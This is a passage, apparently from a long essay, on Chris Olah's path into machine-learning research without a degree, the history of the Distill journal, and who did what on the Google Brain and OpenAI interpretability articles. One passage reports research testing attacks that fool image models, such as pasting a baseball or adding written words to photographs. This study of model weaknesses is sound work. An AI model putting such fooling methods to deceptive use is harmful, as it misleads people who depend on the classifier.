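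Olah then asks whether a network can separate a disc of points from a ring of points around it. The network must rearrange the points until a straight line can divide the two groups. If every layer has only two neurons, this is impossible, however many layers the network has. When a layer's weight matrix W can be inverted, the disc is still inside the ring afterwards. When it can't, the layer flattens everything onto a line or a point, and some of the disc ends up mixed with the ring. A third neuron gives the network a third dimension, so it can lift the disc out of the ring and separate them with a plane.

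Olah tested a new final stage for networks that recognise handwritten digits. It classified each image by comparing it with similar ones, and it reduced an error rate of 1% by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. He also reported that the error rate rose to 4 or 5% when he trained a network specifically for this method. He added that he knew very little about knot theory, on which part of the post depended.

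A potential employer could learn more about Olah from this than from a tutorial, because he had chosen his own question, proved something, run experiments and admitted where they failed. The post would have been a good reason to hire him, even though the line of research led to little. In a 2025 online discussion of *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an article based on his post, Olah wrote that after a decade of trying he hadn't got much traction out of topology.

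Olah doesn't say whether Dean had read his writing. He says only that he gave a talk and Dean made an offer, and that the research he was presenting at the time had produced "very modestly interesting results". Like the writing, the talk was a sample of his work, but it also let the audience ask questions. Most likely, the talk and Dean's discretion got him the internship, with some help from the writing. Public work probably counted for more in the full-time offer, but by then Google had also seen the rest of his work.

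Rylan Schaeffer (2020) is a useful comparison, although he had a computer science degree. He had won a departmental award as an outstanding graduate, but his transcript had several Fs, and he applied for jobs for eleven months without success. He taught himself from research papers, rebuilt their algorithms, presented a paper at a Stanford journal club and wrote an explanatory blog that drew more than 20,000 readers in a month. He then got a summer internship, where his DNA-sequencing algorithm earned a patent. His friends from the journal club encouraged him to keep learning, and he enrolled at University College London. Like Olah, he had contacts as well as readers, and his first opening was an internship, but Olah stayed at Google instead of going back to university.

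Olah also benefited from timing, which later candidates could not reproduce even if they copied his blog, email and talk. He says the field was easier to enter because it was much smaller then and growing very fast for its size. The group had 30 people and more work than they could do, so one senior engineer could take a chance on a speaker he liked.

### Visas, friends and credibility

Olah considers immigration an underrated problem for people without degrees, because almost all US work visas require one. The H-1B, the usual visa for technical staff, is for jobs that need at least a bachelor's degree. Three years of relevant work can replace each missing year of study, so somebody with one year of university would need about nine years of experience.

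Olah instead has an O-1, a visa for people of "extraordinary ability" that has no degree requirement. Applicants need either a major international award or several other kinds of evidence, such as lesser prizes, press coverage, published articles and important original work. Public work can therefore help a foreign researcher get a visa as well as a job. Even an employer willing to overlook a missing degree can't hire an immigrant who has no other way to qualify for a work visa.

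The lack of a visa also kept him in Canada during the fellowship, while many of the other fellows were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and he saw them only on visits. He says he hadn't understood how much easier university makes it for young people to find friends and partners. At Google, even the other interns were PhD students much older than he was, and several colleagues had children his age. After he became full-time, PhD students he hoped to befriend would call him "Dr. Olah" and ask to be his interns.

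Those students had assumed that a Google researcher must have a doctorate. People have less reason to give a young researcher outside such an institution the benefit of the doubt, and they probably don't give it equally to everyone. Someone who doesn't fit their picture of a gifted dropout may need stronger evidence to convince them. People trusted Olah early on because of his fellowship, and later because he worked at Google.

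### Countersignalling

Once a person has enough other evidence of ability, lacking a degree can make them look more impressive. Economists call this countersignalling, in which someone leaves out a signal that less established people need and observers take the omission as a sign of strength.

Suppose a laboratory hires people with degrees if they score at least 70 out of 100 on its other tests, but requires 90 from everyone else. A visitor who knows these rules and meets a researcher without a degree can infer that this person scored at least 90, while a colleague with a degree may have scored only 70. The visitor can infer this only because the laboratory has already selected its researchers. When a stranger applies, the lack of a degree just means there is less evidence about their ability.

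80,000 Hours presented Olah's career by explaining that most would-be researchers feel they need a degree to be taken seriously, and then pointing out that he had none. This contrast makes his achievements seem more remarkable. The short biography on Olah's website lists his employers and *Distill* but doesn't mention his education. He left university because of a trial.

One university even encouraged him to apply for a professorship, which surprised him. He took this as a strong sign that many institutions care more about research results than about where somebody studied. It shows that the missing degree had stopped counting against him, but we can't infer much from it about how the same university would have treated him at 19, before he had those results.

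### Olah's advice on going to university

People ask Olah whether they should go to university perhaps more often than any other question. He published a blog essay about this in May 2020, and his short answer in the interview was that almost everyone who writes to him should go. Working alone requires the discipline to keep going when nobody sets deadlines, which he thinks people often lack.

Olah identifies the exceptions by whether they have already completed a large project of their own without being made to. They also need to be able to support themselves. Many of the Thiel fellows he saw do well had done serious software or scientific projects before they arrived, and some had finished a degree before they were 20. When Wiblin suggested that the path might suit only very talented people, Olah guessed that motivation mattered most, but said he wasn't well placed to advise people very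 different from himself.

Olah would have passed this test because of his 3D-printing work, which he now considers not very useful. The test measures whether people can keep working unsupervised, but those who pass may still need someone like Karnofsky to tell them they have picked the wrong project.

The advice also depends on the profession. Olah notes that nobody can practise law without credentials, and he would be nervous about a doctor without a medical degree. He recommends that people choosing between a machine-learning PhD and an industry lab compare the specific groups they could join, looking at where they would learn most and do the best research. He thinks the PhD quite often offers better mentoring, but that for some people the industry group does.

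## The Distill journal as a place to find and train researchers

Nielsen taught Olah, and Dean took a chance on him. Distill, the online journal that Olah and Carter launched in March 2017, could in principle have offered some of the same teaching and opportunity to people who knew nobody in the field. Anyone could submit an article. The editors worked at laboratories that hired researchers, and in the early days they spent many hours helping authors improve their work. Distill published 30 articles before it closed in 2021. There is good evidence that it trained authors, but much less evidence that it led any of them to a research job.

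### The founders' theory

The founders thought that researchers got little credit for interactive web pages because universities and employers counted papers. In Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, they described a common workaround in which researchers wrote a conventional "proxy paper" about the page so that institutions had something to count. They objected that this added work and divided readers' attention.

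In Distill, the web page itself would be the publication. The journal had a serial number like other journals and registered its articles with CrossRef, which gives publications permanent identifiers. Nielsen (2017), who announced the journal for Y Combinator, expected its listing in Google Scholar to help authors get academic credit. If he was right, more researchers could justify spending time on explanations and interactive graphics, because the work would help their careers.

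One of the journal's stricter rules followed from this theory. Distill refused articles that closely resembled something their authors had formally published elsewhere, partly because the editors didn't want people to see it as a home for blog posts that accompany real papers. An author who chose Distill therefore gave up the chance to publish much the same article at a conference, which was a disadvantage if a future employer counted only conference papers.

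Distill brought authors' work closer to people with influence at the laboratories, although the launch announcements did not mention recruitment. In OpenAI's announcement, Brockman and Karpathy (2017) wrote that Andrej Karpathy would join the steering committee and that Greg Brockman, the founder whom Olsson had contacted about a job, was helping to fund a prize.

### Submission, public review and the prize

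Authors submitted an article by putting its files on GitHub, a site for storing code and tracking changes to it, and emailing the editors. According to Distill's submission guidelines, an editor took about one to four weeks to decide whether the article looked suitable, and peer review then took about one to three months. Reviewers considered whether the article advanced the field's discussion, communicated outstandingly well, and described the work in a way that matched the results.

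Distill published the reviewers' comments along with each article, but authors could keep the comments private if their article wasn't published. Readers could then raise problems with a published article on the same GitHub page. If an author ignored a serious problem, the editors could display it in the article's margin.

It is unclear whether any employer looked at these records, but one who did could learn details that a finished article doesn't show, such as what the reviewers objected to and how the author responded. In their progress report (Distill, 2018), the editors pointed to an article by Gabriel Goh whose early drafts readers could step through one by one. The drafts might also have shown how much an article improved during editing, though probably not who thought of each improvement.

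The founders also planned annual prizes of $10,000 for clear explanations of machine learning, wherever they appeared. Distill's prize page lists $125,000 in initial funding from Olah, Brockman, Dean, DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Authors could not nominate themselves. Such a prize could have helped an unknown author as the Thiel Fellowship helped Olah.

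The judges were supposed to decide by the end of February 2018. They received 59 submissions, several of them lecture series many hours long, and had no good process for evaluating these. In August the editors blamed their own perfectionism for part of the delay and promised a decision by Thanksgiving. They appear never to have announced a winner.

### Readers and citations

By August 2018, Distill had published 12 papers, which had attracted more than a million readers and 2.9 million views. The papers averaged 23 citations each, according to Google Scholar. The editors calculated that this would put Distill in the top 2% of journals in a standard index, but acknowledged that the comparison was somewhat unfair, because it is easier for a journal to publish mostly influential papers when it publishes very few. With only 12 papers, one or two highly cited ones could also have raised the average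 a great deal.

A million readers across 12 papers is an average of at least 80,000 per paper, and more if many people read several. Olah's own blog posts already averaged roughly that many readers, but it was a large gain for an author with no following.

Having many readers did not guarantee that an author would reach someone with a job to offer, and few of these readers did anything with the work that an author could point to. The papers had about 276 citations between them, or one for every 10,500 views. Several articles included notebooks, pages where readers could rerun the code and try their own experiments without installing anything. Over 6,000 people opened one, about 3% of those articles' viewers.

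### Fifty hours on someone else's article

The editors knew that most researchers lacked some of the skills a Distill article required, especially design, so they helped authors themselves. They spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, improving the diagrams, the writing and the presentation of the science. In 2018 they said this help could take 20 to 80 hours per article. The editors were unpaid volunteers with full-time research jobs, and they later compared the effort to writing a short article of their own. According to the journal's guidelines, authors often spent over 100 hours on an outstanding article.

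For an author without a supervisor, this help was probably the most valuable thing Distill offered, and the closest thing to what Nielsen had done for Olah. But a journal turned out to be a bad way to provide it. According to Distill's closing statement, mentors ideally choose a manageable number of people who share their interests, and start while a project can still change. Distill's editors had to deal with everyone who submitted, and their advice often came after the author had settled the article's basic structure.

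Distill's editors also had to judge the authors they were helping. An editor could spend weeks supporting an author and then have to reject the article, which was difficult for both. In 2018 the editors called these dual roles "paralyzing" and said that some authors had suffered slow, indecisive reviews as a result.

Some editors contributed so much that authors offered to make them co-authors. This would have been a fair reward, but an editor could hardly judge their own article independently. Another editor could have taken over the decision, but Distill would then have had one more article by a member of its staff.

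In August 2018 Distill's editors removed mentoring from their official policy and said they would judge complete articles as they stood. They hoped to find ways to help more people at once. Every article still needed significant work from them, so some training continued, though less than before.

Distill recruited some of its authors, but only as volunteer editors. Arvind Satyanarayan joined the editorial team in May 2018, two months after publishing an article in the journal. Sam Greydanus, who had written an article with Olah, was one of four people who drafted the closing statement on behalf of the editorial team. To choose volunteer editors for subjects outside machine learning, the team planned a more formal test, based on a work sample and requiring no degree. A candidate would submit an article, the existing editors would judge how well it explained its subject, and an outside expert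 would help assess the science.

### Critics and the editors' replies

Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, attacked Distill in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2018). He reported that 21 of its 26 authors worked for Google and that 12 of the 26 had been its editors.

These figures count people once for each article they wrote. Anderson's 12 editors were three people: Olah (six articles), Carter (five) and Satyanarayan (one). Distill's list of articles shows that the ten published by then had 15 different authors. The correction doesn't help the journal much, because seven of the ten articles had at least one of these three editors as an author.

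Anderson also disputed the founders' description of Distill as an independent organisation. He found no sign that it existed as a legal entity, and Google owned its web address. Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* names the publisher as the "Distill Working Group", a group of machine-learning researchers based mainly in San Francisco, which leaves Distill's relationship to Google unclear. Anderson was tempted to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal", although he found its public review intriguing. He wanted it to separate from Google and appoint an editorial board. The editors and an adviser did not answer the questions he emailed them. Although Anderson had spent his career in conventional publishing and had an interest in defending it, anyone can check his count.

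Anderson was struck by how little had followed the launch, with only one paper in the first five months of 2018. ML Anthology's *Distill 2017* lists five for all of 2017, including the essay on research debt. Some summaries of the dispute have him complaining that the launch was overhyped. He doesn't say this in the article, but the charge would have had some basis, since so few papers followed the founders' promise of a new "ecosystem".

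Two months later the editors addressed some of these points in their progress report. They didn't mind publishing so few papers as long as the quality was outstanding. They acknowledged that social ties between authors and editors were common in such a small community and often created conflicts of interest. Until then, they had found independent editors for these cases through the steering committee, with help from committee member Ian Goodfellow, a deep learning researcher. They now planned to appoint an outside researcher as acting editor whenever an editor was an author or could not be objective, and to publish that person's name with the article.

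By 2021 the editors were less apologetic. They argued that so few people wanted to write interactive articles that editors were bound to write many of them, and that these were among the best things about Distill. To avoid looking corrupt, they had kept several editors' articles out of the journal, even though they thought readers would have valued them. This is a convincing defence of their motives, but in making it they conceded that the journal relied heavily on its own staff's work. An employer had reason to trust a Distill review more when the author was a stranger to the editors than when the author was a colleague.

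### Why the editors gave up the theory

The editors had come to believe that publishing in Distill made little difference to how institutions judged an article. Open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously even on a personal website, while conservative ones ignored it even in a journal. If so, Distill could change the outcome only at institutions that would accept an interactive article if a journal published it but not otherwise, and the editors evidently found few of these.

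The editors gave no figures or examples, and authors rarely learn exactly why an employer accepted or rejected them. But the editors had good reason to want the theory to be true, which makes their conclusion against it more credible. Their conclusion also fits Olah's own history, since Google took him on as an intern before Distill existed.

The editors also concluded that interactive articles were scarce because they took a lot of effort and few people had both the scientific and design skills to make them. They thought the lack of a journal had little to do with it. The 59 prize submissions partly support this, since they suggest that many people were explaining machine learning, but some did so in lectures, which don't require interactive graphics.

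The journal's low output is weaker evidence that the skills were rare, because the editors were overworked and slow to review. Some of the shortage may have been of editors rather than authors. But if the skills were that rare, an employer could learn more about an author from a finished article, even though the journal had not trained many more people like them. The exception would be an article whose design came from 50 hours of an editor's work.

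The editors had lost faith in the journal's label, so they thought most authors should publish their own work. Distill had given authors from different institutions a neutral place to publish together, but authors could do the same by setting up a separate website for each article. David Ha, who co-wrote one of the earliest Distill articles, had already done this with the journal's free template. The editors also argued that researchers often get faster and more constructive comments by asking colleagues informally than by going through a journal.

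This advice suits people who already have colleagues. The editors recognised that peer review can help junior researchers who have nobody else to ask, but doubted that a journal was an effective way to provide that help. Those researchers often had no other source of feedback, so Distill's closure probably hurt them more than it hurt researchers at Google or OpenAI.

The editors considered handing the journal to someone else but decided against it because they wanted to preserve its odd character. They also did not want to keep running it half-heartedly, partly because Distill's existence might discourage others from starting something better. They attributed their burnout partly to conflicting goals. They had wanted to mentor people they also had to reject, and to write for a journal that was supposed to be independent of them.

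### Where the authors came from

In its first two years, Distill mostly published people who already had research jobs. By Anderson's count, Google employees accounted for about 80% of authorships up to June 2018. Olah or Carter, both at Google Brain, was the first author of six of the first ten articles. Another of the ten, *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (2017), was written by Awni Hannun of Stanford University alone. It explains how to train speech recognisers when nobody has marked which part of a recording matches which letter.

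The editors' share fell later. The table excludes the two editorials and counts each of the journal's two "threads" (collections of short articles) as one article.

| Period | Articles | With Olah, Carter or Satyanarayan as an author |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 to early June 2018 | 10 | 7 |
| Mid-June 2018 to 2021 | 20 | 6 |
| Total | 30 | 13 |

Not all of the other 17 articles came from outsiders. Mordvintsev, for instance, who had made the DeepDream images at Google, led a thread on self-organising systems. The table shows that Distill came to depend less on three of its editors, but it does not show how many of its authors had no connection to a laboratory.

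### Where they went next

There is reason to think a Distill article led to a job if its author joined a laboratory after it was published and someone involved said the article mattered. Satyanarayan's case does not qualify because he had been at Google Brain since 2017, before his article came out. There is no documented link between Hannun's article and a later job.

Goh is a more promising case. His *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) explains a technique that speeds up training by carrying over part of each step into the next. The editors thought it was one of the best examples of what Distill was for, and reported that Goh had discovered gaps in his understanding while turning his ideas into an interactive diagram. By 2020 he was a co-author of the Circuits articles with Olah's team at OpenAI. The momentum article came first and Olah certainly knew it, but there is no documented link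 between it and Goh's place on that work.

In *Visualizing and understanding RNNs*, a 2019 episode of the podcast Practical AI, Andreas Madsen described himself as a freelancer in Denmark with a master's degree in mathematical engineering. His clients wanted products that were sure to work, which ruled out most deep learning, so he freelanced for part of the year and spent the rest doing unpaid research with his university. He had no PhD, but years of web development had taught him to program interactive graphics. He submitted his article through Distill's website, which was open to anyone.

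The article, *Visualizing memorization in RNNs* (Madsen, 2019), compares three kinds of network that read text one character at a time and guess the whole word. One was the LSTM, which Olah had explained in his tutorial, and another was a simpler relative called the GRU. Madsen measured how strongly a guess depended on each earlier character:

connectivity = ‖∂y / ∂x‖

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the earlier character, and y is the score the network gives to the correct word. A large value means that a slight change to x would change the score a lot, so the network is relying on that character. Readers could move the cursor over a passage to see the important characters highlighted.

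The GRU and the LSTM had almost the same accuracy, 52.0% and 51.4%. But when the word "grammar" appeared for the second time in a passage, the GRU predicted it from one letter, apparently by using the earlier words, while the LSTM needed at least four. Madsen warned that this might not hold for other data or settings, and told Practical AI that it would be wrong to conclude that GRUs have better long-term memory in general. He was more interested in showing that two networks with similar accuracy can work differently.

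Distill published Madsen's article about eight months after he finished writing it. He sometimes heard nothing for months and had no idea whether the journal would accept it. Ludwig Schubert and Olah gave him what he called "amazing feedback", and he credits them and the reviewers with dramatically improving the article. But he had to make all the graphics himself, as the 2018 policy implied. By the time the article appeared, Olah was running his own interpretability team at OpenAI, so Distill had introduced Madsen's work to someone well placed to recruit him.

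There is no record that the article led to a job at a laboratory, and it isn't known whether Madsen wanted one. Fifteen months after it came out, TWIML AI's *Neural Arithmetic Units & Experiences as an Independent ML Researcher* (2020) still introduced him as an independent researcher. The programme discussed how hard it was to work with limited resources and how important it was to find collaborators. By then he also had a conventional academic credit. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had chosen his paper on networks that do exact arithmetic for a spotlight.

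Madsen announced in November 2024 that he had finished a PhD at Polytechnique Montréal and Mila, a Montréal research institute, after four and a half years of work on interpretability, so he must have started around the middle of 2020. In February 2025 he announced that he had joined Guide Labs, a company that builds language models designed to be interpretable. Neither announcement mentions the Distill article. The article and the conference paper may each have helped him get the PhD place, but he already had a doctorate in the subject when Guide Labs hired him.

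## Who worked on interpretability at Google Brain and OpenAI

Most of the people who worked with Olah and Schubert on interpretability at Google Brain and OpenAI already knew someone in the group, but Madsen got their attention by submitting an article through a website open to anyone. Thirteen people wrote the group's five main articles between 2017 and 2021, and each article ends with a statement of who did what. These statements are unusually good evidence about the work, but they don't mention anyone's degrees.

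### The thirteen authors

"Feature Visualization" came out in November 2017, and Olah and Satyanarayan followed it with "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" in March 2018. In "Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases" (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues mapped what a whole layer of a network can represent. "Zoom In" appeared in March 2020. In "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" (March 2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues studied a model that links pictures with words.

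The table's third column gives the year a person first appeared in the acknowledgements of one of these articles, if that was before they became an author.

| Person | Author in | First thanked | Main contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | all five | – | Research ideas, code, much of the writing, mentoring |
| Ludwig Schubert | all five | – | Software tools, large-scale computing, diagrams, some research |
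| Alexander Mordvintsev | 2017, 2018 | – | Original code, earliest interface demonstrations |
| Shan Carter | 2018, 2019, 2020, 2021 | 2017 | Design, tools, most of the 2019 experiments and text |
| Ian Johnson | 2018, 2019 | 2017 | Diagrams, original inspiration for the atlas |
| Arvind Satyanarayan | 2018 | 2017 | Most of the final interfaces, writing |
| Katherine Ye | 2018 | 2017 | Early interface prototypes |
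| Zan Armstrong | 2019 | 2018 | Interactive diagrams, writing |
| Nick Cammarata | 2020, 2021 | 2019 | Detailed study of circuits, tools, writing |
| Gabriel Goh | 2020, 2021 | – | Research techniques, leadership of the 2021 article |
| Michael Petrov | 2020, 2021 | – | Engineering, discovery of neurons |
| Chelsea Voss | 2021 | 2020 | Experiments on fooling the model, writing |
| Alec Radford | 2021 | 2020 | The model under study, research advice |

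Olah has no degree, by his own account. The articles and their author lists don't show which of the other twelve had a machine-learning PhD, a PhD in another subject, no PhD or no degree, and the missing information isn't evidence that they lacked a PhD or a degree.

Job titles are also an unreliable guide to who did the research. Carter had done most of the experiments for the activation atlas, but when he announced it on Google's research blog, he signed the post as a software engineer (Carter, 2019).

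Cammarata's start may have resembled Olah's in some ways. An undated, unsigned profile, me.sh's *Nick Cammarata*, says he was in the first class of Thiel Fellows, then co-founded a company called Orbit before joining OpenAI. Even if this is accurate, it doesn't show whether he has a degree, since some fellows had finished one before they were 20.

### Building interfaces at Google

Much of the group's early work went into making a network's numbers readable. At each position in an image, a layer produces a long list of numbers, one for every channel, and knowing that one channel has a value of 6.3 is of little use to a person. Since 2015, Mordvintsev had been building demonstrations that combined these numbers with feature visualization. In early 2017, Olah generalised the demonstrations and added attribution, an estimate of how much each part of the network contributed to its answer.

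One result was the "semantic dictionary", a name Johnson and Olah coined. It shows each channel's value next to a picture of what the channel responds to. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a user can see that the network has detected floppy ears and how strongly this supports the answer "Labrador retriever".

A layer still has too many channels for anyone to read them all. The group therefore had a program combine them into a few groups by matrix factorization, which approximates one large table by multiplying two smaller ones:

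A ≈ P · G

The matrix A has a row for each image position and a column for each channel. Each row of G describes a group of channels that tend to be active together, and P records how active each group is at each position. A reader can then look at a handful of groups instead of every channel.

Olah wrote most of the code for this and for attribution. Ye made early prototypes that showed attribution at different places in the image, and Johnson built a diagram that traced groups of neurons from layer to layer. Satyanarayan created most of the final interfaces, with Carter's help on the design, and worked with Olah on a general scheme for deciding which displays made sense together. Schubert wrote the software that spread the computation across many machines. At least four of the seven authors therefore worked largely on interfaces.

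Olah and Satyanarayan did not fully trust what their interfaces displayed. They knew that many attribution methods were unreliable, and that an input's estimated contribution can depend on the order in which the inputs change. Suppose a network's output is x · y, and both inputs start at zero. If x rises to 2 first, the output stays at zero until y rises to 3, when it becomes 6, so the whole increase seems to come from y. If y rises first, it seems to come from x. The problem is small between neighbouring layers, where the calculation is nearly linear, and they thought attribution was reliable there.

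### Testing a picture with a baseball

The activation atlas was mostly Carter's work. His program recorded a layer's responses to small regions of many photographs, usually one million responses, and arranged them on a flat map with similar responses close together. It then divided the map into a grid, averaged the responses in each square and made a picture of each average. Viewers could compare the maps of successive layers and see, for example, areas for animals split into areas for more specific kinds of animal.

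Carter and colleagues used the maps to look for mistakes the network might make. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they found a detector that apparently responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball onto a photo of a grey whale, and the network's top classification changed to "great white shark", while a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

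They then tried ten such pasted images, each on 1,000 photographs. The network switched to the intended wrong answer in about two out of five cases, or about half if the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They also compared the results with random noise, to check that the pasted images weren't just hiding part of the photograph. Schubert did the numerical analysis.

A person had used the map to predict a mistake before testing for it, which is better evidence of understanding than an attractive map. Carter and colleagues admitted that some comparisons revealed no such weaknesses, that they had tested only one network, and that computer-designed images fooled networks far more reliably. The maps looked quite different when the researchers changed the settings, and maps of slightly different networks were hard to compare. Finding a useful prediction still required someone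 who could program the map, look through it patiently and guess what an odd picture meant.

### The move to OpenAI

Neither Olah nor his managers thought Google was the right place for the team he wanted, so he had already moved to OpenAI when Google announced the atlas. "Zoom In," published a year later, lists OpenAI as the employer of all six authors, including Olah.

The thirteen authors had different relationships to the new team:

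- Olah, Carter and Schubert had worked together on the earlier articles and continued at OpenAI.
- Cammarata, Goh, Petrov and Voss first appeared as authors while at OpenAI. OpenAI may have hired some of them for the Clarity team, or they may have transferred from other work there.
- Radford was a collaborator from elsewhere in OpenAI. He had developed the model that the 2021 article studied, and he advised Goh every week.
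- Mordvintsev, Satyanarayan, Johnson, Ye and Armstrong did not write either of the two articles from the OpenAI period.

The core of OpenAI's team had therefore already published together, which greatly reduced the risk of hiring someone with an unusual background. Olah knew from several projects what Carter and Schubert could do, so he didn't need to infer it from their degrees.

It is harder to tell what OpenAI expected of candidates it didn't already know. Its safety team advertised an engineering job in late 2018, but that is weak evidence of what Clarity expected of a researcher. None of the five articles explains how anyone was hired.

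### What the Clarity team did all day

The Clarity team shifted its focus from neurons to the weights between them. Olah had begun trying to explain neurons from their weights in 2018, and wrote several tools for doing so. Goh took this further and noticed a recurring pattern in which negative weights make a neuron more specialised by letting features it should ignore reduce its output. Cammarata then studied much larger and deeper circuits, while Schubert analysed neurons that detect boundaries between fine detail and blur.

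One circuit in "Zoom In" shows why the work took patience. InceptionV1 has separate neurons for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. The two sets develop side by side over three layers and inhibit each other, and later neurons combine them to recognise a head facing either way. Neurons that detect a head attached to a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. The network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced something so orderly.

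To find this, someone had to follow the connections through four layers. Each connection is a small grid of weights, because the features' relative positions matter. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, so one person spending ten minutes on each would need almost ten months of full-time work before studying any connections.

The team borrowed many of its ideas from outside machine learning. Cammarata introduced the comparison with systems biology, where researchers look for small patterns that recur in networks of genes or cells. Two acquaintances, Nick Barry and Nikita Obidin, had told him about these patterns, and Voss had helped with references. In 2019 the neuroscientist Brian Wandell criticised the team for not using tuning curves, which plot how a neuron's response changes as, for example, a line rotates. He also pressed them to study neurons in families. The team thought his advice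 made the work much stronger.

A machine-learning PhD would have helped somewhat with this work, but it would not usually have taught someone to map a neuron's responses like a neuroscientist or compare circuits like a biologist. The team could learn these skills from other people because it shared its work before finishing it. Olah had presented the main ideas in a 2019 talk and discussed them informally with several research institutes.

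Individual authors did several kinds of work. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), one of the later circuits articles, explained how the network builds its curve detectors from simpler lines and edges. Olah developed the initial understanding of this, and Cammarata worked out the details. Cammarata also designed many of the diagrams, with help from Carter and Olah, and built software that let readers reproduce the figures. Olah built a version of the curve detectors by hand, and Cammarata extended it. They tested it by showing curves of many sizes and angles to both the handmade and the original detectors and comparing the responses.

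The group warned that it was hard to separate people's contributions to different articles in the series. An employer would have had the same difficulty judging one member from the published work, but a former colleague could probably have quickly said who was good at what.

### The Spider-Man neuron

The team's last major article with Olah applied these methods to CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text. Petrov wrote software to find the images that most strongly activated each neuron, and he and Goh used it to discover a neuron that responded to Spider-Man in several forms. Goh and colleagues called such neurons "multimodal" because photographs, drawings and written words could all activate them. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) compared them to a human neuron from a famous 2005 study that responded to the actress Halle Berry. Cammarata had suggested the comparison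 with the brain, and it became the framework for the team's whole article.

Goh led the research, and much of his work was making the search faster. He developed a way to find neurons for a given concept without training anything new, and a form of feature visualization that could show the different kinds of images that activate the same neuron. He also studied how the model builds complicated concepts, such as emotions, out of simpler ones.

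Cammarata did some of the checking by hand. He labelled more than 1,500 images to estimate

P(an image belongs to category c | the neuron's activation is a).

The measurement is the probability that an image belongs to a category, such as pictures of Donald Trump, given how strongly it activates the neuron. If a neuron detects Trump, this probability should be high for the images that activate it most. The measurement also covers weaker activations, which a page of the top images leaves out. Cammarata found that some neurons behave quite differently at medium activations than at strong ones.

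Radford noticed that CLIP was learning to read. When the team discovered that the model used written text to classify pictures, he suggested trying to fool it by adding words to an image. Voss tested this attack and found that it worked both when CLIP chose between written labels with no further training and when a simple classifier used CLIP's internal numbers. She then wrote that part of the article and studied how individual neurons respond to dictionary words.

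According to Goh and colleagues, Olah "actively mentored each member of the team", helped with the text and set its style. This takes much more commitment than choosing good applicants. Nielsen had given Olah the same kind of attention several years before, and a team that hires people from unusual backgrounds needs somebody willing to mentor them. This also limits the team's size, since Olah could mentor seven co-authors individually but not seventy.

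### How people joined

The acknowledgements are the best clue to how people joined this group. Ten of the thirteen became authors in the series after the 2017 article. Eight of them had already been thanked in the acknowledgements of an earlier article in the series, usually for comments or conversation. The other two were Petrov and Goh, who had published his own article in Distill in 2017.

Some of these people were probably collaborators by the time Olah thanked them. "Feature Visualization" and "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" appeared four months apart, so Satyanarayan, Johnson, Carter and Ye may already have been working on the second when the first came out. Carter had also founded Distill with Olah. The cases of Armstrong, Cammarata, Voss and Radford are more informative, because each became an author about a year after first appearing in the acknowledgements.

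Giving helpful comments didn't guarantee a place in the group. "Zoom In" names nearly 70 people in its acknowledgements, and only two of them, Voss and Radford, co-wrote the 2021 article. Most of the others had jobs elsewhere and probably weren't looking for one. Still, getting to know the group's members and commenting usefully on their drafts was a good approach for an outsider who wanted to work with them.

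The team gave strangers one way to do this by running a public channel about the circuits work on the messaging service Slack. Distill told newcomers that they could ask there for a small project. The channel had more than 300 members by mid-2020, and the Distill Slack as a whole had more than 600 by January 2021, according to Cammarata and colleagues. Stefan Sietzen, who gave detailed feedback in the channel, took many of the ideas further, and Olah and colleagues looked forward to publishing his work.

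ML Anthology's *Distill 2020* lists nine authors for the whole circuits series. Seven appear in the table above. The other two are Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, so the series was open to people outside the usual group, though nothing indicates that either got a job from it. Even if the channel had led to several jobs, a randomly chosen member would have had a very small chance of getting one.

### After Olah left

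Three of the six people who wrote "Zoom In" had probably left OpenAI within a year of publishing it. By the time the CLIP article appeared in March 2021, Olah had left and was helping to start Anthropic. The article lists Carter's employer as Observable, a data visualization software company, and lists no employer for Olah or Schubert.

Cammarata, Goh, Petrov, Voss and Radford were still at OpenAI. Axios described Goh as OpenAI's lead researcher on Clarity, so the project continued for at least a short time after its founder left.

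Cammarata later started a project at OpenAI that used language models to explain the neurons of other language models. William S, who worked there from 2021 to 2024, gives a similar account in *William S's Shortform*, which describes refining one of Cammarata's ideas into a method for generating these explanations, then managing four people who studied a model's features in context. The approach addressed a limit of the Clarity team's work, since nobody could inspect every neuron in a large language model by hand. The project's first results, published in 2023, were discouraging. Even by its most generous measure, it found good explanations for only about 1.7% of neurons.

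### Cammarata's return to InceptionV1

Cammarata is now a researcher at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In October 2026 he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay in which he concluded that he and Olah had misread some of their best-known evidence and argued that most individual neurons are understandable after all.

"Zoom In" described a car detector in InceptionV1 whose output spread into several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They thought the network was saving space by storing two unrelated things in the same neurons, which would work as long as cars and dogs rarely appeared together. The idea led many researchers to train a second model to separate the concepts stored together in the first.

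Cammarata and Olah found that circuit in 2019. It would be superposition only if later neurons read the scattered pieces and recovered the car, and Cammarata now reports that none do. He says this was the only example the team showed, and as far as he knows, nobody has published another with the right structure.

He also has a new explanation for the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects a V shape that the two have in common, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

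Cammarata's strongest experiment starts from the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had found almost no understandable neurons. He trained new versions with later improvements to the network's design but the same size and training data, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily understandable. This is hard to explain if networks mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons, since the new versions were no larger. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than for arbitrary mixtures.

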